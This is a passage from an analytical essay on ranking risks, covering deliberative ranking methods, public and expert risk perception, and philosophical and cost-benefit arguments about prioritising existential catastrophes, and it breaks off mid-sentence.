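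Surveys give her argument some support. The National Academies report that non-specialists judge dangers partly by how dreadful, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic they seem, whereas specialists tend to use "risk" to mean expected deaths per year. Statistics about "actual risks" often do little to change the public's attitudes. But persistent disagreement need not be about ethics. People may distrust the statistics, or feel a dread that they would not endorse on reflection.

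Some apparent preferences also depend on how the options are described. In one experiment, people imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. When the researchers gave the results as death rates, 44 per cent chose radiation, but only 18 per cent chose it when the same results were given as survival rates. The effect was just as strong among doctors. An analyst who wants to respect people's values therefore has to find out which of their preferences stay the same when the wording changes.

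The gap in Vermont between the advisory committee and the public also suggests that people rank dangers differently partly because of what they know, and not only because of their values. The committee had spent a year learning about the dangers, which probably explains part of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the committee members were not the people who had answered the survey.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

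Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that calling every unknown danger a "risk" hides how little people may know. He asks whether anyone can define the possible outcomes and whether there is any basis for giving them probabilities. The two answers produce four conditions:

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
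| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

In Stirling's scheme, analysts can strictly calculate expected harm only when they know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but do not know how likely each one is. Under ignorance, they cannot even complete the list. Chemists once considered CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, particularly harmless. Nobody had estimated the probability of an ozone hole because nobody had thought of it.

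Values enter most directly through ambiguity. A biologist may be able to predict how often genes from a modified crop will spread to wild plants, but people may still disagree about whether the spread itself is a harm. Stirling thinks reasonable people can also disagree about where to draw the boundaries of a system, how to weigh health against the economy, and how much the future matters. He uses Arrow's theorem, a mathematical result about combining people's preferences, to argue that no single answer can be definitive.

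To show how much such assumptions matter, he charted 32 major studies of the risks of modern coal power, each of which expressed the damage as a sum of money per unit of electricity. The results differed by orders of magnitude, so he needed a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1,000 cents per kilowatt-hour. A reader who saw only one of the studies could easily have mistaken its precise figure for a settled one.

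The chart is strong evidence against trusting any single estimate, but weaker evidence against ranking. Some of the studies included global warming and others did not, so they did not all measure the same thing. Changing an assumption can alter a ranking only if it affects the options differently. If pricing each death at ten times the original figure makes coal and oil look ten times worse, their order stays the same, but including global warming could easily change the order of coal and nuclear power.

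In 1998 and 1999, Stirling and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification, tried to make such assumptions explicit. They interviewed twelve specialists from government, universities, industry and campaign groups about ways to grow oilseed rape in Britain. The participants chose a total of 117 criteria, then scored and weighted the options under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Different weights and technical uncertainties explained some of their disagreement, but they differed mainly over which issues to include and how to frame them.

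Even so, organic farming did better than genetically modified crops on environmental criteria across a wide range of perspectives. Twelve specialists cannot represent a country, and the environment was only one of their concerns. But the exercise showed that people who disagree about values may still agree on some comparisons, and that nobody can tell which comparisons those are until the participants have stated their criteria.

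### Whether ranking narrows politics

Hornstein's political objection is that technical decisions favour organised interests. A company that can regularly pay for scientists, economists and lawyers can influence a risk calculation more than most citizens can. He thinks the best environmental laws come from "republican moments", when public anger at a disaster pushes Congress to disregard the usual lobbies. If officials had to rank the risk behind every public alarm before responding, they might miss those moments.

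Jasanoff's *Risk and Regulation* describes how unexamined social and cultural preferences become part of formal methods of analysis, after which people stop noticing them. People may be less likely to challenge an assumption deep inside a model than an explicit speech in favour of industry.

Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, goes further and argues that quantitative risk assessment has served mainly as a "political technology" for restraining agencies. The EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxins has lasted more than thirty years, with estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand and no agreed criteria for when to stop. Boyd thinks the demand for more science has turned political disputes into endless arguments about models, while people remain exposed. Supporters of ranking had wanted to stop waiting for better data, but in Boyd's account risk assessment has itself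 become a reason for delay.

Esty, who had worked on policy at the EPA, accepts that special interests manipulate regulation but thinks open analysis with clear rules makes this harder. He points out that Love Canal, a notorious toxic waste site, led to Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up such sites, which he calls one of the most wasteful environmental programmes ever. The example weakens Hornstein's case for trusting public alarm. But whether a clean-up is wasteful depends partly on whether people value removing an unwanted danger for more than the cancers prevented, so the example would not persuade every critic. Esty's better argument is that Hornstein does not separate faults that analysts could correct from the basic idea of comparing risks. Boyd's evidence has a similar limit, because an agency can put dangers into rough groups without first agreeing on a legally defensible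 estimate for each.

In *Not by Risk Alone*, Shifrin accepts most of what the critics say about values, but her argument still leaves a reason to rank. She warned in 1992 that budgeting by risk could crowd out other aims, including distributing risk more equally and comparing different ways to reduce it. She also described the alternative, a research budget that Congress assembled from separate laws and individual spending items. One official told her that a former head of the EPA had joked about measuring "risks to the Administrator". Shifrin concluded that any effective system of priorities will embody values, and that it should use more criteria and choose them openly.

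### The same charge against existential risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) apply this critique to the study of existential catastrophes. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines the total view of welfare with transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond present human biology) and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future).

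These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers shaped the field, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. His definition puts a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as one driven extinct by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this equivalence unintuitive.

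A more neutral definition does not fully solve the problem. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then work out what its potential is, during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without first knowing which futures would count as a loss. They object similarly to definitions like the one Greaves discusses, because "a large fraction of expected value" leaves both the fraction and the value open. They prefer Bostrom's explicit commitments, which a reader can at least see and reject.

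Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people hold the underlying values. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a rare view can be correct, but they argue that a small group with rich supporters and growing political influence should not decide alone which dangers everyone must accept. The survey of philosophers provides little evidence about attitudes to extinction, which people may want to prevent for many reasons other than consequentialism.

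The field's categories raise the problem of grouping again. Ord separates direct existential risks from "risk factors", which make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly, and gives priority to the direct risks. He considers artificial intelligence the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp object that this category covers many possible disasters, each with its own speculative mechanism, while climate change can contribute to several other dangers without causing extinction by itself. They would ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction. That is a better question than whether something belongs on the list, but harder to answer. When two processes are dangerous only in combination, there is no obvious way to divide the risk between them.

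Their last charge is that the response to a danger may do harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and almost any measure can seem justified if the supposed threat is extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite the American Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. They also mention a study of natural disasters that found more deaths under governments with more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disasters. The study may not have accounted for everything that leads governments to use such powers, but the historical examples are enough to make the concern reasonable.

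Defenders of risk analysis already accept that responses can be dangerous. Esty describes the work of John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who call such side effects "countervailing risks". One of their examples is that American fuel-economy rules led manufacturers to build smaller cars, which protected people less in crashes. The harm done by a response counts against that response, but a danger may still belong at the top of a list when the first proposal for dealing with it is bad.

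Cremer and Kemp want the study of catastrophes to continue. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that researchers can make their work more objective by defining terms precisely and stating assumptions. They recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethical question of how bad it would be. Researchers could then compare an asteroid strike with an engineered pandemic by the chance that each would end humanity, and people with very different values could accept the result.

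Comparing either of them with a disease that is killing people now would still require a judgement about how much future lives count. Ranking dangers by this year's deaths also involves that judgement, because it gives future lives a weight of zero.

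## The case for settling criteria by structured deliberation

Many people don't have to decide how much future lives, fairness or worst cases should count until somebody asks them to rank dangers. Advocates of structured deliberation therefore think that people can start ranking before they agree on the criteria. They expect that if people study the same facts, compare the dangers one criterion at a time and explain their reasons to each other, some of their disagreement will disappear and the rest will be easier to understand.

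Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University turned this idea into a repeatable, testable method. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complain that earlier rankings had used widely varying categories and criteria, and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, concede that this did little harm in many of the regional exercises sponsored by the EPA, which were mainly meant to get people talking. But they argue that regulators who intend to act on a ranking need a method with a sound justification and evidence that it works.

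### How the method works

Experts first sort the dangers into a manageable number of categories. This already requires choices of value, as Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) acknowledge in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*. The experts also choose the criteria, which the researchers call attributes. These include deaths and injuries, along with measurable stand-ins for dread and uncertainty, such as how far people can control their own exposure and how well scientists understand the danger.

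The experts then write a summary sheet of about four pages on each danger. The first page has a standard table of the criteria, and the rest explains how the danger causes harm, who is exposed to it and what people already do about it. Wherever possible, the table gives a best estimate with lower and upper bounds.

After that, a small group of participants meets for several hours with a facilitator:

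1. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the dangers by overall judgement, which the researchers call a holistic ranking.
2. Each participant ranks the criteria by importance. The researchers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the dangers.
3. Each participant looks at where the two rankings differ, thinks about why, and revises the first one.
4. The group discusses the dangers and produces a joint ranking.
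5. Each participant makes a final ranking, which may depart from the group's.

An invented example shows what the third step is for. Suppose the criteria are deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event, and serious injuries, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Danger X scores 20, 100 and 10, and danger Y scores 60, 20 and 50. A participant has put X first by overall judgement, but her answers imply weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

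X: (0.5 × 20) + (0.3 × 100) + (0.2 × 10) = 42

Y: (0.5 × 60) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.2 × 50) = 46

She may decide that the worst case had frightened her into overrating X, and put Y first. Or she may realise that worst cases matter more to her than she had admitted. If she moves weight from average deaths to the worst event, X comes first once the worst event's weight exceeds a third. Either way, her ranking then fits her stated values better than before. She could still be wrong about the dangers, since both rankings rely on the same sheets.

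### The trial in an invented school

For their first tests, the researchers prepared materials on 22 health and safety risks to students at the fictional Centerville Middle School. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tried the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked the risks individually and in groups. The holistic and calculated rankings agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups. For a set of risks that the researchers call "high-variance", the two types of ranking agreed less well, and participants agreed less with one another.

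Participants' rankings also became more alike. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between two participants rose from 0.59 in their first rankings to 0.86 in their last. They rated their satisfaction with the group's ranking at about 4.8 out of 6.

The participants ranked the risks similarly, even though they did not always agree about which criteria mattered most. The trial therefore shows that people may not need to agree on criteria to produce similar rankings. This weakens the objection's second premise, even though the trial does not quite show that deliberation produces agreement on criteria. People have to settle their differences about weights only when a risk is much worse on some criteria and much better on others.

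It is less clear why the rankings converged. Participants may have learned from one another or gone along with the group. In a statistical analysis of the managers' final rankings, the group's ranking had a coefficient of 0.65 and the individual's own first ranking only 0.29, but either explanation would produce that pattern. The similarity between groups is better evidence, because people cannot conform to a group they never met. But all the groups had read the same materials, so they shared any errors in them.

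Researchers can test how much the materials affect people's rankings by varying them. In their progress report, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck describe plans for an experiment with four versions: short verbal descriptions, tables of numbers for an anonymous "Risk A" and "Risk B", descriptions together with tables, and the full summary sheets. If people rank a risk much higher when they know its name, they are responding to something the table leaves out, which could be a prejudice or a criterion the experts forgot.

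The managers may also have agreed partly because of their profession. Their first rankings were already fairly similar, and risk managers presumably share some training and habits of thought. The task was also easier because the school's risks were familiar and all fell on the same students, so nobody had to weigh one population against another.

### Comparing dangers without a discussion

Seeing the dangers side by side may achieve some of what deliberation does. Rocks, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Engaging with Comparative Risk Appraisals*, surveyed 2,065 adults in England about 12 environmental risks, including flooding, air pollution, foot-and-mouth disease, coastal erosion and genetically modified organisms. Participants read a short description of each risk, then used sliders to rate how seriously each would affect the environment, the economy and society, with all 12 risks on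 the screen at once. They did not discuss the risks with one another.

Participants' assessments differed from experts' earlier ones when they judged the risks one at a time, but when they compared all 12 together, they ranked them much as the experts had. That makes sense, because it is hard to know whether coastal erosion is "very serious" without thinking about what else might deserve the label.

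The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. Rocks and colleagues could make only a "subjective" comparison between the two groups because of how the expert data had been collected. They saw similarities for coastal erosion, water quality and air quality, but the public thought wildlife losses less likely than the experts did, and saw genetically modified organisms and engineered nanomaterials as more serious risks. The public's average scores for combined impact ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, with three risks tied at 4.6, so the order in the middle means little. The public sample was also better educated than the English population, with 41 per cent holding degrees compared with 31 per cent nationally.

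Agreement with experts is a sign of accuracy only if the experts are right. Dagonneau, Rocks and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic risk appraisal*, checked experts' judgements of the same 12 risks against published research. They compared severity ratings in 36 cases and found a statistically significant difference in eight. The two sources agreed reasonably well about environmental harm, less well about economic harm and least consistently about social harm. Some risks were judged by as few as three experts, so the tests could easily have missed real differences. Even for familiar dangers, then, expert judgement is a more reliable standard for environmental harm than for social harm.

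### What the public expects to cause extinction

A panel on existential catastrophes would start from much less settled opinions. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without giving them a list to choose from (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

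| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| Artificial intelligence | 9% | 17% |

Elsey and Moss call the two polls' rankings remarkably consistent. That is true below the top two places, but climate change comes first in one poll and nuclear war in the other. The order at the top also depends on how answers are grouped. In the 2024 poll, 75 per cent of people mentioned war or weapons of some kind and 65 per cent mentioned climate change or another environmental problem, so war overtakes the environment when both categories are broad.

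Nearly twice as many people chose artificial intelligence from a list as named it unprompted, even though most people in the list poll seem to have chosen fewer causes than those in the unprompted poll named. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI on their own, or may worry about looking silly if they name it. If so, whoever writes the list for a panel can influence the result before anyone has read a summary sheet.

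These polls also do not measure how likely people think each cause is. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of artificial intelligence causing extinction by 2100 was about 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Two people could both put artificial intelligence on their list of three while disagreeing about its probability by a factor of fifteen. People may also think a cause likely without wanting the government to deal with it first. Polls like these show what a panel would have to discuss, but they are a poor substitute for the discussion. Opinions about artificial intelligence may also have changed since 2024.

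### When the danger has no precedent

In 2012, researchers with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security tried the Carnegie Mellon method on ten national dangers. The 26 participants were members of the public, who met in three groups, one in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica, California. The researchers reviewed more than 400 technical publications to prepare the summary sheets, which covered 17 criteria. The groups ranked the dangers as follows:

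| Danger | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 (tied) |
| Nuclear detonation by terrorists | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Bombings by terrorists | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Toxic industrial accidents | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Oil spills | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
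| Anthrax attacks | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Cyber-attacks on infrastructure | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

All three groups agreed on the order of 34 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten dangers. That is a substantial partial ranking from people who began the day knowing little about the subject. The main exception was nuclear terrorism, which ranked first in one group and sixth in another and appears in five of the 11 pairs on which the groups differed. The rankings of Groups 2 and 3 still have a correlation of 0.78, so two rankings can be highly correlated overall despite a serious disagreement about a single danger.

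The participants disagreed about nuclear terrorism mainly because they disagreed about its probability. Some pointed out that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others thought terrorists would use one sooner or later, because weapons had always spread and improved. The experts could not settle the matter, because nuclear terrorism had the widest range of estimates on any of the sheets. In this method, experts are supposed to supply the facts so that participants can concentrate on values. Here the participants had to judge the probability themselves, and a day of discussion gave them no way to discover who was right.

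Experts cannot write a summary sheet about a danger that nobody has thought of. If they know of a danger but have no record of it, their best estimate may be a judgement within a range that covers several orders of magnitude, and the calculated ranking depends heavily on which value they choose. The third step of the method gives no protection against a bad estimate, because people can adjust their overall judgement to match a calculation that is badly wrong.

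People can still use their values to decide how bad a nuclear explosion in a city would be, compared with a series of hurricanes, without knowing the probability of either. A facilitator could ask them to rank the dangers twice, first with the lowest estimate for the unprecedented danger and then with the highest. If its rank stays the same, the uncertainty does not matter to the ranking. If it moves from sixth to first, the panel can report both ranks and the assumption behind each, which would be more informative than an average rank of three or four that might match nobody's considered view.

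### People who cannot join the panel

The homeland security sheets described harm to the United States over a single year. None of the 17 criteria covered future generations, although one covered environmental damage. The participants could have agreed on everything and still left out most of the people an existential catastrophe would affect.

The simplest remedy is to add future people to the criteria, as Vermont's advisory committee did. This makes the issue visible, but people alive today still decide how much weight it gets. Another proposal is to appoint someone to speak for future generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions, and a similar official could question a panel's assumptions or present a case to it. A third approach asks some participants to imagine themselves in the future. In a 2015 planning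 exercise in the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents deliberated as if they were living in 2060.

Imagining life in 2060 may help people take a neglected water system or a store of nuclear waste more seriously. It is less suited to extinction, because someone who plays a resident of 2060 takes for granted that there will be residents. An official who speaks for future generations can reasonably guess the interests of people who will live whatever happens. It is much more controversial whether people who would never exist because of an extinction have any interests to defend, and supporters of the total view and of person-affecting views disagree about how bad their absence would be. Instructing the official therefore means taking a side in the kind of dispute that the panel was supposed to settle by deliberating.

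Reserving seats for proxies raises the same problem in numerical form. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that 100 billion more will live if humanity survives. In a panel of 26 with seats in proportion to numbers, future people would have 24 seats and could outvote everyone alive. If F is the number of future people, P the number of present people and w the weight of a future life relative to a present one, the future's share of the seats would be

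wF ÷ (P + wF)

If seats stand for weights, giving future people two seats out of 26 would treat about 150 future lives as equal to one present life, though organisers might think two seats generous. Seats need not stand for weights, and one good advocate can persuade the whole panel. But if the panel ends with a vote, the organisers have to decide how many votes to give the advocates for future people.

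Deliberation still lets participants hear the arguments for different weights and find out which of their rankings depend on those weights. Some will discover that they would give priority to preventing a catastrophe for the sake of people alive today, so they need not agree about the unborn. But participants cannot obtain the consent of future people or ask them whether the proxies represented them well.

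### Whether the agreement travels

Structured deliberation also leaves out most living people. Most of the 26 participants in the homeland security trial had answered online advertisements, and each received $100. They approved of the government using their rankings, at 4.5 out of 6, but the rest of the country had no reason to feel bound by them. The participants' views had become more alike partly because they had spent five or six hours studying the dangers, and people outside the trial had not done that.

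American state and local projects had already faced this difficulty. Jones reports that they normally change the views only of people who help develop and discuss the analysis. In his experience, a ranking's usefulness depends more on who took part than on its technical validity. California's project did one of the most extensive technical analyses, but its statewide advisory committee had no opportunity to review it fully, and no ranking followed.

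That creates a tension within the case for structured deliberation, because researchers need a fixed procedure to test it and compare results across panels, but participants are more likely to accept a procedure they can change. In Maine, representatives of industry, environmental groups, communities and government worked on a ranking for three years, and a subcommittee spent six months designing the method for the final meeting. According to Jones, the process "was overhauled within three hours of the first day". The change may have made the ranking more legitimate to the participants, but it would have ruined a controlled trial.

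Running more panels would help with part of the problem. If panels with different members and political views keep ranking two dangers in the same order, that order is unlikely to depend on who took part. Organisers could then publish the comparisons that hold across panels instead of one panel's complete list. The Department of Homeland Security later took a step in that direction. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how officials there sought a consensus on which cross-border threats, from terrorism to invasive species, stood out from the rest.

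Outsiders also need to know why a panel chose its order. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck argue in their progress report that decision makers should receive a "thick description" explaining where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. By the end of 2000 they had tested a draft on three volunteers. A reader could accept the panel's reasons for ranking one pair of dangers and reject its reasons for another. Rocks and colleagues provide some evidence of how outsiders respond to a ranking they had no part in, although experts made this one, not a citizens' panel. When shown the experts' assessment of the 12 environmental risks, participants in the English survey expressed moderate confidence in it.

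## The case that the largest catastrophes come first on most criteria

Human extinction would be worse than almost anything else in nearly every respect. It would kill more people than any other event, nobody could reverse it, and it would end every culture and unfinished project. People who could never agree on how much weight to give each criterion might therefore still agree to rank it first.

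The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts this argument, begins *High risk, low reward* with a comparison by Derek Parfit. One war kills 99 per cent of humanity, and another kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse, partly because it would also prevent the lives of all later generations.

A danger that would be the worst on every criterion if it happened can still rank low because it is very unlikely. Supporters of the argument therefore have to show that extinction is bad enough to outweigh its improbability. They have done so in two ways, with and without counting future people.

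### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom argued in his paper "Astronomical Waste" that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare and is neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for anyone acting out of impartial concern: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

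Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the sum behind Bostrom's best-known claim. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, that this continues for a billion years, and that each of them lives for a century. The future then contains 10¹⁶ lives. If somebody reduces the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is

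10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they exclude space settlement. The result is so large that precise agreement about criteria seems unnecessary. If a future life counts for only a hundredth of a present one, the tiny reduction in risk is still worth a million present lives. It is worth more than a project that saves a thousand people today as long as a future life has more than 1/100,000 of the weight of a present one. The same margin allows for errors in the probability.

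But Maxipok also assumes that survival matters far more than how good the surviving civilisation is. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges this assumption while accepting that effects on the distant future matter most. In one example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would be permanent and somewhat authoritarian, and would make the future 5 per cent less valuable.

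Forethought separates the two effects. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids one. If action x changes these from P₀ and K₀ to Pₓ and Kₓ, the gain in expected value is

(Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀)

In the example, the first term is 0.01K₀ and the second is −0.05K₀, so the world government does more harm than good. Anyone who follows Maxipok would still support it. But the 5 per cent loss is invented, and with a loss of less than 1 per cent the world government would do more good than harm.

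Bostrom defends this by arguing that likely futures may be either very good or nearly worthless, because a reasonably good civilisation would tend to improve until it was close to the best possible. Forethought replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or that groups with different values might divide the resources of space, so the future could have almost any value between the extremes. Nobody has evidence that settles this, but the dispute shows that people can give the far future overwhelming weight and still disagree about what to do first, because they disagree about what would make it good.

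### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and focus on nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Their proposals for the US government include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety.

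They put the cost at under $400 billion over ten years and assume that the whole package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
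2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

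The package passes the test on assumptions that Shulman and Thornley deliberately made unfavourable. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, a discount rate of 3 per cent and each life valued at $11.8 million, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This argument avoids any dispute about the unborn, but it still depends on knowledge, because nobody has measured the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. For Americans alive today, the package breaks even at just under 0.08 points on the unfavourable assumptions. Using published estimates, they put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 per cent, so a cut of 0.1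 points would remove about a twentieth of it. If the true risk were ten times lower and the package still removed a twentieth, the package would cost more than its benefit, which would be about $65 billion on the unfavourable assumptions and about $160 billion even with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate.

Their case for preparing for pandemics is more secure because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have actually happened. They have occurred about once a century, though that is thin evidence for a rate. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

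Cost-benefit analysis values lives by what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, a practice that some critics of risk ranking reject, and this version counts only American lives. It also tests only whether a measure is worth its cost, which is a lower standard than coming first. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. If all 5 billion people are counted, the figure falls to $80,000, or to $16,000 if the package reduces the risk by 0.5 points. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Nobody could spend $400 billion on bed nets at that price, but a donor who counts everyone alive equally and ignores future people might reasonably buy nets first. A government that mainly serves its own citizens might reasonably start with the package, since Shulman and Thornley think it would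 save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do.

Shulman and Thornley also warn that Bostrom's kind of argument "overshoots" if governments adopt it. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for very small reductions in risk. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would be entitled to do so.

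They expect cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much anyway, because it would already justify funding the most effective measures, leaving less risk for each further measure to remove. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread and a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation if it does, so that the overall risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though it does not show how quickly they set in.

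### People who would never exist

The two routes differ on whether it is a loss if people never come to exist. On the total view, it is. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad, a position called neutrality. Thorstad thinks neutrality may defeat Bostrom's argument whatever the numbers are, and the arithmetic supports him. Even a very small weight multiplied by 10¹⁶ gives a large number, but a weight of zero gives zero. Bostrom's argument therefore requires agreement that future lives count for something, but not on how much.

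A person who thinks the total view has a 10 per cent chance of being right could give each future life a tenth of the weight of a present one. This assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale, and Forethought reports that philosophers have reached no consensus on how to compare value across theories, or on whether such comparisons mean anything.

Public opinion is not settled enough to help. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure was 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermist arguments could persuade many more people. The survey also shows that a panel's view of extinction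 could depend heavily on how its organisers put the question.

The future could also be bad. Forethought considers the view that there is a limit to how much good things can add to the value of the future, but no limit to how much suffering can subtract from it. On that view, even a tiny chance that someone will fill the accessible universe with suffering could outweigh everything good that humanity might achieve, and survival would have negative expected value. Forethought treats this as a reason to doubt such views, but anyone who accepts one would have to rank extinction near the bottom of the list of dangers.

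### Discounting and tiny probabilities

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life 500 years ahead counts for about 1/145 of a life today, because 1.01⁵⁰⁰ is roughly 145. The effect on the future as a whole is even more striking. If every year is equally good and the discount rate is d, all future years together are worth

1/(1 + d) + 1/(1 + d)² + 1/(1 + d)³ + … = 1/d

years. At 1 per cent, Bostrom's billion years are therefore worth 100 years, and his 100 million expected lives shrink to ten. A choice between two rates that look almost the same, 0 and 1 per cent, changes the answer by a factor of ten million.

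Many philosophers see no reason to value a benefit less merely because it comes later. *High risk, low reward* distinguishes this "pure time preference" from discounting a future benefit because it may never arrive. People who reject the first can still accept the second, since humanity may not survive long enough to enjoy the benefit. Shulman and Thornley's argument hardly depends on the issue, because the benefits they count arrive within ten years, and even the harsh rate of 7 per cent only halves them.

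Another judgement concerns how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists often write as θ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a society that can use transformative AI to grow faster, but at a greater risk of extinction. When θ is above one, a planner who wants the best outcome accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the economy would grow. When θ is one or less, the planner accepts much more, and the amount depends more on how much faster growth would be. Two governments that agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

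Bostrom's argument also conflicts with a common reluctance to let tiny chances of vast rewards decide everything. Forethought compares a guaranteed utopia, with 100 billion happy people alive at any time, with a gamble that offers a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. It thinks that, on a common-sense view, no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. Setting an upper limit on value would support that answer, but it would also make the good an action does today depend on how well things went for ancient societies or aliens, because their welfare would count towards the limit.

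A rule of ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million has different results depending on whether contributions are counted together or separately. Suppose 100,000 donors together pay for a programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The whole cut is well above the threshold, but each donor's share is one in 100 million, well below it. Under the rule, a government should fund the programme, but no individual donor should contribute. Refusing to act on tiny probabilities is therefore a stronger objection to private giving based on Bostrom's figures than to a large public programme.

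### Thorstad's model

Thorstad accepts the total view, expected value and a zero rate of pure time preference for the sake of argument, and tries to show that the conclusion still does not follow. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

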